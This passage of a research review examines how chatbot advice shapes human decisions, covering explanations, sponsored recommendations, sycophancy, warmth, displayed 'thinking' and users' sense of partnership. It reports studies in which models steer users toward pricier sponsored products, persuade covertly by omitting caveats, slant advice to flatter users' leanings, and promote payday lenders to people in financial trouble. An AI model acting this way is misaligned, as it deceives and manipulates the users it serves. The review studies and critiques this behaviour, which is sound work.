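A recommendation can also change who seems responsible for the decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with an explanation of the older kind, which showed how much features of the car contributed to the prediction.

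The AI was originally right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered some of the data so that it was right about only half of the cars in the experiment. On average, participants changed a right judgement to a wrong one 0.995 times and a wrong judgement to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice lowered the average score by about 0.4 cars out of 12.

After the task, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. People who had seen explanations rated it as more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which perceived transparency was linked to harmful switches in opposite directions:

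- Among people who gave the AI similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (−0.255). Understanding the basis of a recommendation may help people see when it is wrong.
- People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible, and both beliefs went with more harmful switches. Competence contributed +0.211 and responsibility +0.217.

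The total was −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = +0.173, so greater perceived transparency was associated with more harmful switches overall. The total for helpful switches was almost the same, at +0.174. People who found the AI more transparent seem to have followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

In the lease example, the explanation might show the tenant that the chatbot considered only the rent, and so remind them of the possible move. Or its clarity might convince the tenant that the chatbot is competent and would be to blame for any mistake, even though the tenant would still have to pay the break fee.

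This is a plausible account of why explanations have mixed effects, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured beliefs about competence and responsibility after the task, when someone who had followed the AI several times might call it competent to justify having done so. Perceived transparency and trust were also so closely correlated (0.774) that their effects are hard to separate. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which is too weak in a sample of 200 to rule out chance.

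### Advisers with something to sell

So far the adviser has had no stake in the decision. If the chatbot's operator earned a commission whenever a tenant signed a two-year lease, the arithmetic would still be right, but the chatbot might mention that rents often rise and leave out the break fee.

ChatGPT carries ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers have used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, lists "answer independence" among the company's principles, meaning that ads do not influence the answers. In September, however, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents". Users who click an ad can talk to a chatbot sponsored by a business, and that conversation itself serves the advertiser.

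Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how easily an operator could steer a model's recommendations. They told 23 models to act as assistants on a flight-booking site and suggested, without insisting, that the models favour sponsored airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Among leading models, the rate ranged from 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

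The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of users who seemed well off and 48.6 per cent of those who seemed poor. A richer traveller may mind the price less, but still gains nothing by paying double for a similar flight. A chatbot needs to know about a person's circumstances to advise well, but Wu and colleagues show that the same information can lead it to steer some people towards a sponsored product more often than others.

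These experiments tested models with invented users, whereas *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more likely to suit the reader than any other.

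| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

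Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that were sponsored, and the reported score is the average across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 per cent of participants with the persuading chatbot noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it favoured, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias.

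Conversation alone made little difference, since the chatbot with neutral descriptions did not significantly outperform the search page. The persuading chatbot praised sponsored books and matched them to the reader's tastes, while giving the other books caveats and short, flat descriptions. Salvi and colleagues found that the caveats and flat descriptions were more strongly associated with a sponsored choice than the praise was, although they did not vary these techniques experimentally. Outright false claims were rare, so a reader who checked every statement about the recommended book might find nothing wrong and still miss much of the persuasion, which was in what the chatbot wrote about the alternatives.

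The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A rough calculation puts the plausible range between a 12-point reduction and a 1-point increase. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but they removed at most a modest part of the effect. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable.

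The study's low stakes limit how far its results apply to a lease. Taste in books is personal, and a sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, only 30 to 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five points in the groups whose chatbot tried to persuade them and by about one point in the search group. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine conviction. It could also mean that most people cared little about the choice, which would make them easier to steer than a tenant committing to 27,600 in rent.

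Earlier experiments also found that many users miss commercial influence. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that chatbots shifted people's choices without their noticing. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of 179 people, 49 per cent noticed no ads even when the chatbot's replies included a disclosure. People rated replies with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than ordinary replies, but found the chatbot less trustworthy when the ads were disclosed. The book experiment suggests that this loss of trust may not change what people choose.

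A user may do better by first asking the chatbot for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment with a simulated user who did this. The table showed both prices, which made the cheaper flight the obvious choice. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent across ten openly downloadable models, and from 53 per cent to zero across two older OpenAI models.

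This works best when the table includes the facts that should decide the choice. A table of monthly rents would make the two-year lease look better, and the tenant would need to see the break fee as well to recognise the risk. A table would also do little to help someone who shouldn't buy any of the products. When a simulated user described being in financial trouble, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues counted these by searching for lenders' names and similar phrases, so they would also have counted a reply that warned against such a loan, though they found few such cases in a small check.

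### When the assistant can act on its own advice

In all these experiments, people could ignore the recommendation. An assistant that can buy a ticket or sign a lease may act before anyone has judged its recommendation. Matschak and colleagues argue that users of such systems increasingly decide whether to hand over a whole task instead of judging each recommendation. Someone who hands over the whole task accepts every answer, as User A did, and so never uses their own judgement.

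The user is also less likely to supply the missing fact in time. Reading "take the two-year lease" may remind the tenant of a possible move next year. If the assistant signs straight away, the tenant may remember only when the confirmation arrives, and by then leaving after a year will cost 2,300. This can happen several times in a long task. Matschak and colleagues therefore recommend keeping users informed about intermediate steps and letting them intervene before the system does anything consequential.

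Advertisers can also influence the user indirectly, through the assistant. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines ads placed in the results that an assistant receives from outside tools. The tenant might see only the final choice of flat, with no sign that a letting site had paid to influence that choice.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that publishers want assistants to pass their ads on to users, but users would rather not see the ads, and assistant companies have little reason to show them unless they are paid. One proposed solution is for publishers to share their advertising revenue with the assistant companies, which would give those companies a financial interest in what their assistants show.

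Wu and colleagues tested a related case, in which the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in about nine out of ten cases (the paper gives both 88 and 94 per cent). The experiment measured whether models mentioned the alternative, not whether they would buy it without asking, so the user could still refuse.

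## Dialogue: follow-up, warmth and agreement

A tenant who doubts the chatbot's lease recommendation can say so, and the chatbot will respond to the doubt. The exchange then starts to look like two parties working on a problem, and many users describe it as a partnership. Five conversational moves contribute greatly to this impression.

| Move | Between people | From a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "We" ("we should check the break fee") | Commits the speaker to a shared task and often to a share of the blame | Fits the style of the conversation, but the chatbot will not pay the fee |
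| Clarifying question | Shows that the asker lacks a fact and means to use it | Useful if different answers lead to different advice |
| Acknowledging a point | Shows that the listener has understood it and thinks it matters | May come before advice that ignores the point |
| Conceding | Costs some pride, so the objection was probably good | Costs nothing, so a bad objection may get the same response |
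| Inviting objections | Promises that a good objection could change the speaker's mind | Useful if later replies treat good and bad objections differently |

People also use these moves insincerely, as when a salesman says "we". But a listener can usually hold the speaker to them, and someone who concedes every point soon loses credibility.

The tenant can test some of the chatbot's moves. A clarifying question served a purpose if the answer changes the advice, as when the tenant reports a 70 per cent chance of moving after a year and the chatbot switches to the one-year lease. To test a concession, the tenant could raise a false objection, such as that 24 times 50 is 2,400. If the chatbot concedes this too, its other concessions are little evidence that the tenant's objections are right. Whether such moves could ever amount to reasoning together is a separate philosophical question.

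### Talking to an AI about its predictions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people understand and judge an AI's predictions. Each of the 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. They decided first without the AI, then again after seeing its prediction. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot study, people working without the AI had been right about 60 per cent of the time.

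One group saw only the prediction. A second group also saw a dashboard of five explanations of the older kind, including a ranking of the facts that most influenced the prediction and the smallest change that would reverse it. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot with buttons, and in one of these groups the chatbot also referred to the facts the participant had relied on. The last group typed questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which selected explanations and put them into words.

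| | Agreed with the AI | Good corrections accepted (RAIR) | Bad corrections rejected (RSR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot using the participant's own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every form of explanation made people agree with the AI more and reject fewer of its bad corrections. The GPT-4 group rejected the fewest, significantly fewer than the dashboard group. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

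According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. The objective measure of understanding compared the three facts that participants considered most important with the facts that had most influenced the AI. On this measure, the GPT-4 group did worse than all the other groups with explanations. It also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

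The result for the GPT-4 chatbot is less secure than the general pattern because He and colleagues recruited that group later, as a follow-up. The RSR figures also rest on very few decisions, because they count only cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the AI was wrong about only three applicants.

He and colleagues suggest that the over-reliance came from an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe that one understands how something works more thoroughly than one does. Someone may feel sure of how a zip works until they try to explain it. Similarly, a conversation about a prediction might lead people to feel that they understand the AI, and so to trust it when it is wrong.

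The experiment by He and colleagues did not test whether the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. In a direct test, participants would rate their understanding, write down how the AI reaches its decisions, and then rate their understanding again. If the rating fell, the first one was probably inflated. The experiment provides only correlations. People who felt that the explanations had taught them which facts mattered tended to reject fewer bad corrections (correlation −0.29) and were no more accurate (0.05). An illusion of understanding would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to trust automation, which was correlated with both higher ratings of the explanations and fewer rejections.

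### Warmth and the decision to check

Dashboards and chatbots differ in many ways, including tone. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied the tone of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 while keeping the content the same. They gave 199 people the chatbot and six factual questions with four options each. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

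Each participant saw three right and three wrong answers. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further. Participants could message the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Whether people checked depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, and warmth made no detectable difference either. People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. The researchers measured this trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

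Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's wrong answer (coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues call its influence on reliance indirect. Warmth did not change who checked or significantly reduce accuracy, and only seven participants mentioned it when explaining their choices. The researchers think warmth nudged people towards the chatbot when their sources conflicted, but they did not test this explanation.

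Warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much (coefficient 0.66, p = 0.057). This result just misses the usual threshold for significance, but the two estimates are too close to suggest that warmth has a special effect on agreement with wrong answers. It more likely makes people more willing to accept any answer, as explanations did in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues. Warmth could increase agreement with wrong answers without reducing accuracy because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected "Asian elephants" might have chosen another wrong animal anyway.

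The evidence for an effect of warmth is modest, since it is one significant result among many tests. The study also compared a very warm chatbot with one that was already fairly warm, since participants rated even the neutral version 4.78 out of 7 for warmth. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) found that the tone of an AI's explanation affected people's opinions on controversial topics. For film recommendations and predictions of reoffending, the effect depended on the user's age, gender or personality.

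In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot was right exactly as often as the neutral one, but in a real product, warmth may reduce accuracy. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to that paper's title, training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when an accurate reply would do neither. A sycophantic chatbot would give a tenant who leans towards signing a two-year lease reasons to sign it, and a tenant who leans against it reasons not to.

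*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews the main measurements. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues examined whether five assistants matched users' views, gave way on factual matters or copied users' mistakes. In a more recent study of advice about personal relationships, Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

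Training on human ratings can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. A reward model of the kind that Ouyang and colleagues trained learns scores that predict which of two replies a rater will prefer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If raters choose the reply that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time when the two are otherwise equally good, the reward model will score that reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

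Training on these scores could turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The ideal result of this training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the earlier model. If β is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.6, and a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88 per cent of the time after it.

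Real training does not reach this ideal, and raters also reward accuracy, which often leads them to prefer replies that disagree with the user. Developers can add comparisons in which the better reply corrects the user. The calculation therefore shows how ratings could produce sycophancy, but not how much they produce in any actual model.

### Sycophancy in current models

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured sycophancy in 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They sent each model 60 opening messages. In each message, a user described one of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger, and mentioned leaning one way. Every model, on average, gave more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024. Varying how much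 three of the models reasoned before answering made little difference.

They then studied how such advice affects people. In a March 2026 study, 1,510 adults in the United States each made ten of the decisions. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and for about two-thirds of the decisions they discussed it with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes before choosing. For some of these conversations, the researchers had told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

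| | Points for the user's leaning that the chatbot raised | Points against it that the chatbot raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 40% | 26% |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 45% | 15% |

The researchers listed the relevant points for each decision, and these percentages, calculated from the paper's regression, are shares of that list. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the ordinary chatbot as 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point that supported the user. That figure adds the gaps for two opposite kinds of point, so the difference for a typical point is about 14 percentage points.

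The more sycophantic chatbot differed mainly in what it left out. A reader could therefore check every statement it made and still miss the slant, as in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between such people who had no conversation. It also made participants somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer (by 0.12 standard deviations). The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that this kind of advice would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

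Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount their advice accordingly. This would explain why advice slanted beyond the usual level was less useful, and why people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. But Conlon and Schwardmann did not observe this discounting directly. Even the ordinary chatbot raised about a quarter of the opposing points, and some of these may simply have been new to the participants.

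Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The differences were tiny, but they suggest that users may like the amount of agreement they already get, and that training on their ratings would not make models more and more agreeable.

These were short conversations about decisions with small stakes, and agreement may do more harm in other settings. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who consulted a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict were less willing to repair the relationship than people who consulted an AI designed to avoid sycophancy. They also cite Sun and Wang, who found that agreement without flattery increased people's trust in an AI but hardly changed their attitudes on the topic. Trust gained this way may be miscalibrated, because agreeing with someone does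 not make an AI more accurate.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the two-year lease is the better choice, and an adviser agrees with the plan to take it. How much this should reassure the tenant depends on how often the adviser would also agree with a bad plan:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agrees if right) / P(agrees if wrong)

A candid friend might agree with 90 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with 95 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

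| Adviser | Chance the plan is right if the adviser agrees | Chance the plan is right if the adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Candid friend | 82% | 11% |
| Sycophantic chatbot | 54% | 20% |

The chatbot's agreement should barely change the tenant's mind, even though it agrees with more of the good plans than the friend does. Its disagreement is much more informative, because a chatbot that usually agrees rarely objects without a reason. Hearing it agree five times in one conversation adds little to hearing it agree once, because the tenant's stated leaning influences every reply.

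A chatbot that agrees with the user can still give good reasons. The rent calculation is correct whether or not the chatbot would have been equally encouraging about the shorter lease. The tenant could also start a new conversation, claim to lean towards the one-year lease, and compare the points the chatbot raises. If it endorses both plans, its endorsements don't help the tenant choose, but the tenant now has arguments for each side.

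### When follow-up questions help

Follow-up questions can also reveal facts the first reply omitted. For example, asking "What would I owe if I left after a year?" brings up the break fee, whichever lease the tenant prefers.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who asked the chatbot more questions gave more accurate answers. Each person also tended to do better on questions where they sent more messages than usual. Visiting more ordinary web pages was not associated with accuracy. The researchers fixed the chatbot's first answer in advance, but a live model with web search handled the follow-ups, so asking again gave the AI a second attempt at the question. The association between messages and accuracy was small, and participants sent no messages on more than three-quarters of the questions.

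The way people talk to a chatbot may also affect what they can do later without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. In the main experiment, 111 people played the end of a game with help from GPT-5.5, sending it at least five messages, and then played two similar endings alone. Another 100 people played all three without help. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time so that its advice would vary in form more than in accuracy.

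Language models classified each message. A message counted as "thinking aloud" if the writer stated some of their own reasoning, and as a "solution request" if the writer asked for the move outright.

| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with score while the AI helped | Correlation with later score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Solution requests | +0.38 | −0.22 |

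Players who asked for moves did well with the assistant but worse once it was gone. An earlier experiment with 139 Connect Four players also linked thinking aloud to better play afterwards.

Overall, the assistant raised players' scores in the first game from 21.5 to 27.3 discs out of 64. In the later games, these players did no better than people who had never had help; the difference was 0.25 discs and could easily be due to chance. They still rated their own success in those games higher (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale). However, players who thought aloud in at least 40 per cent of their messages outperformed the unassisted group by 1.78 discs per game.

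The study can't show that thinking aloud caused the better play, because players chose how to talk to the assistant. People who study the board closely may both explain themselves more and learn more. The association persisted when Li and colleagues controlled for players' first unaided move, their confidence in it and their self-rated skill, but these measures were crude and hardly predicted later scores. The participants had also passed a prompt-writing test, so they may not be typical users.

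Li and colleagues showed experimentally that a message's form affects the reply. They rewrote real messages while keeping the board and the earlier conversation the same. Asking directly for the next move made the assistant more likely to supply it, while asking about the previous move made it more likely to describe the position. Players who thought aloud by naming a move and asking whether it was any good were also often told which move to make, while those who asked why something had happened seldom were.

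One player wanted to place a disc on g2 because it would capture the most pieces, and insisted that White could not then take the corner. The assistant traced the diagonal and showed that White could. The player had not realised that diagonals counted, and giving a reason had exposed the mistake. This player later tied for the best score when playing without help. Another of the top scorers had lost the assisted game badly and complained that the assistant was unhelpful because it kept telling them to think about the opponent's options.

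The assistant in this study could correct players reliably because it already had the best move, but a chatbot advising on a lease has no such answer. If the tenant writes, "I'll take the two-year lease because I can always leave early", the chatbot might point out the break fee, or it might agree that flexibility is important. Stating a reason gives the chatbot something to correct, but also reveals which answer the tenant wants. The tenant can reduce the risk that the chatbot simply agrees by giving the reason without the preference and asking what would make the reason wrong.

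## How users experience a chatbot as a thinking partner

Many people describe chatbots as partners in thinking. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they hoped for, 17.2 per cent gave answers classed as "cognitive partnership", which covers brainstorming, refining ideas and working through problems together. An American academic said it was like having "a faculty colleague who knows a lot" and never gets tired. When asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values, people most often raised unreliability (26.7 per cent).

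A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed list of questions and choosing follow-ups to suit each answer. Claude also sorted the transcripts into categories and picked out quotations, which Anthropic's staff then reviewed. The 17.2 per cent is therefore the share of answers that Claude classed as describing something like a partnership, and many of the people who gave them may never have used the word.

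Anthropic's figures don't establish that more users worry about AI's reliability than think with it, because experiences and worries seem to have been counted differently. Anthropic seems to have put each person's experience into a single category, since the shares add up to 100 per cent. A programmer who mainly talked about speed would count under productivity (32.0 per cent) even if they also talked problems through with Claude. A person's worries, however, could go into several categories, and people averaged 2.3 each.

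The figures also depend on what Anthropic asked Claude to look for. When Claude searched whole interviews for people who said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, it found 37 per cent instead of 26.7. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* warns that a badly worded question can make a related sorting tool misclassify conversations. Good and bad experiences often went together. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say AI had improved their decisions.

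Volunteers from one product's user base are not a sample of the public. Someone who had tried Claude and given up on it was unlikely to take part, and the interview asked about hopes before fears. Some people may also have softened their criticism because Claude was asking the questions. Anthropic (2026) separately surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over and weighted the results to match the population. In that survey, 56 per cent worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. The figure was 46 per cent among people who used AI daily at work and 62 per cent among those who never did, so a study of users alone would have missed the most worried group. (Only 16.3 per cent of the Claude users raised a similar worry, but they had to think of it themselves, whereas the survey offered a list.)

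People may also misjudge how they use chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. It distinguishes using a chatbot as an oracle, which means asking it for a judgement or decision on a personal question ("Which lease should I take?"), from asking for help in reaching one ("What should I take into account?").

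Participants underestimated how often they had used chatbots as oracles. After seeing the analysis, many were surprised and dissatisfied, and resolved to do it less. Someone who sincerely calls a chatbot a thinking partner may therefore have often asked it for verdicts. The evidence comes from a small group willing to share their histories, and a language model sorted the prompts. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a prompt also doesn't show whether the person followed the answer.

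### How displayed thinking changes the impression

Users may feel that a chatbot is a partner partly because of what it displays before it answers. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 234 people in the United States. Each participant told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve, such as going to bed too late, and a recent situation that had caused a difficult feeling, such as guilt after an argument. The chatbot gave short advice on each problem.

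The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the advice. For 77 people, the panel contained emotionally supportive text, such as an aim to provide "a safe and supportive environment". For 80 people, it contained a promise of expert guidance based on reliable evidence. The other 77 saw no thinking. Participants then rated the chatbot.

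| Average rating | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall perceived empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Emotional thinking made the chatbot seem significantly warmer and more empathetic than no thinking did. Expert thinking significantly raised ratings of understanding and trust. Competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although Cox and colleagues describe the expert version as seeming more competent, based on participants' comments. Participants rated the chatbot as more empathetic when they discussed feelings than when they discussed habits (53.3 vs. 49.1), but the type of thinking had similar effects for both topics.

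GPT-4o wrote the advice from the same prompt in every group, so the display changed people's impressions without changing how the chatbot produced its advice. The displayed thinking came from a separate prompt that told GPT-4o to describe its values and intentions rather than its reply, so it was not a record of how the model arrived at the advice.

The wait may explain part of the effect, since only the groups with a panel had to watch it for five seconds. One participant felt that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". The wording probably mattered too, because emotional thinking scored about ten points higher than expert thinking for emotional responsiveness (p = 0.047), even though both lasted equally long.

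Displayed thinking could also backfire. Some participants found the emotional version fake or patronising, and one said the expert version had raised hopes of a strategic, personal answer, which made the basic advice more disappointing. Several people said the thinking made them more willing to follow the advice, but the researchers did not measure whether they did.

### Attributing a mind and taking advice

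Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as understanding or feelings, to things that are not human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare reading a chatbot's replies to seeing a face in a cloud. People normally encounter fluent, responsive language only from other people, so it gives a strong impression of a mind. Knowing that the text comes from a program may not remove that impression.

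Whether people rely on a chatbot they experience as a thinking partner seems to depend on the kind of mind they attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to compare the populations of pairs of countries. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers. Participants also rated how capable they thought ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states.

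People were more likely to switch to ChatGPT's answer if they credited it with more intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and slightly less likely if they credited it with more feelings, such as happiness and fear. People who believed ChatGPT was conscious tended to say they trusted its advice more in general (correlation 0.25), but they did not tend to take more of it (−0.10). Asking people how much they trusted ChatGPT would therefore have been a misleading way to tell who relied on it.

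In this experiment, participants' ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence were unrelated to the accuracy of its advice, and those who received better advice did not accept it more often. The people who relied most on the advice had no better reason to do so than the others. However, participants got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to notice how accurate the advice was.

These results are correlations. General enthusiasm for technology could lead someone both to call ChatGPT intelligent and to accept its answers, a point Freire and colleagues make about the experiment. They add that nobody has established whether human-like design leads people to hand over more of their thinking in the long run. The experiment also concerned facts about countries, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships.

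In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, emotional thinking raised ratings of empathy and warmth, which are closer to feelings than to intelligence. Emotional thinking might therefore do little to make people accept factual answers, although the experiment by Yazan and colleagues gave modest evidence that a warm style increases agreement. Nobody has tested the whole chain from what a chatbot displays, to the mind people attribute to it, to the advice they take.

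### Being understood, thinking harder and deciding for oneself

After a long conversation with a chatbot about a lease, a tenant might feel that they have been understood, that they have thought the question through, and that the decision is their own. These feelings are easy to confuse, but any of them can be mistaken while the others are justified. A tenant who types in every relevant fact and accepts the recommendation without reading it has given the chatbot enough information to advise well, but has thought little about the choice.

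Cox and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether users feel understood, because they randomly assigned the displays of the chatbot's thinking. Participants rated whether the chatbot had understood their goals, needs and intentions, as part of a scale for understanding and trust. Displaying expert thinking raised the score on this scale by ten points compared with displaying no thinking, though the same prompt produced the advice. People can evidently feel better understood even when the advice takes no more account of what they said.

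Evidence on whether users think harder with a chatbot is mostly indirect. In the Claude interviews, 33 per cent of people mentioned that AI helped them learn, and nearly all of them were speaking from experience. Another 17 per cent mentioned a decline in people's ability to think, and about half of those had seen it first hand. One heavy user in the United States said, "I don't think as much as I used to." These reports describe how people feel about their thinking, which may differ from how much they actually think.

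A Stanford research group used Anthropic's data to study what people do in conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic's summary, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced, but varied in how much they understood and learned from it. Giving instructions and making edits takes effort, so it could easily feel like thinking a problem through. The study also found that friction was often productive, because correcting a misunderstanding made people clarify what they wanted.

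Comparing how users feel with how they later perform is more informative. In the Othello experiment by Li and colleagues, some players had help from an AI and later played without it. They then rated their success higher than other players did, but played no better. Freire and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which consulting an AI made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers.

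On deciding for oneself, a Japanese student told Anthropic's interviewer that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". Other people may do the opposite and mistake a chatbot's ideas for their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well 184 people could remember where ideas came from. Participants thought of 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each. At both stages, they alternated between working alone and with a chatbot. A week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether each idea and each sentence came from working alone or with AI.

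Participants' memory of where an idea came from was worst when the idea and the sentence had different origins. Compared with ideas that participants had thought of and written up alone, the odds of correctly naming the source were 95 per cent lower when the idea came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86 per cent lower when the idea was the participant's own and the chatbot helped with the sentence. If a person correctly named the source of 95 per cent of their unaided ideas, these reductions would lower their accuracy to about 49 and 73 per cent. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

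Since participants chose between only two sources, they must have claimed some of the chatbot's ideas as their own and credited the chatbot with some of theirs. Perhaps they remembered who had written the sentence and assumed that the idea came from the same source.

Remembering where an idea came from is only part of knowing whether a decision was one's own. The tenant might correctly recall that the chatbot first suggested the two-year lease, and still have chosen it by weighing the break fee against the chance of moving. Or the tenant might have thought of the lease first but settled on it only because the chatbot approved. Zindulka and colleagues studied short ideas rather than decisions, so their results show that people can lose track of a chatbot's contribution, but not how often they misjudge who made a choice.

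### Building a false belief with a chatbot

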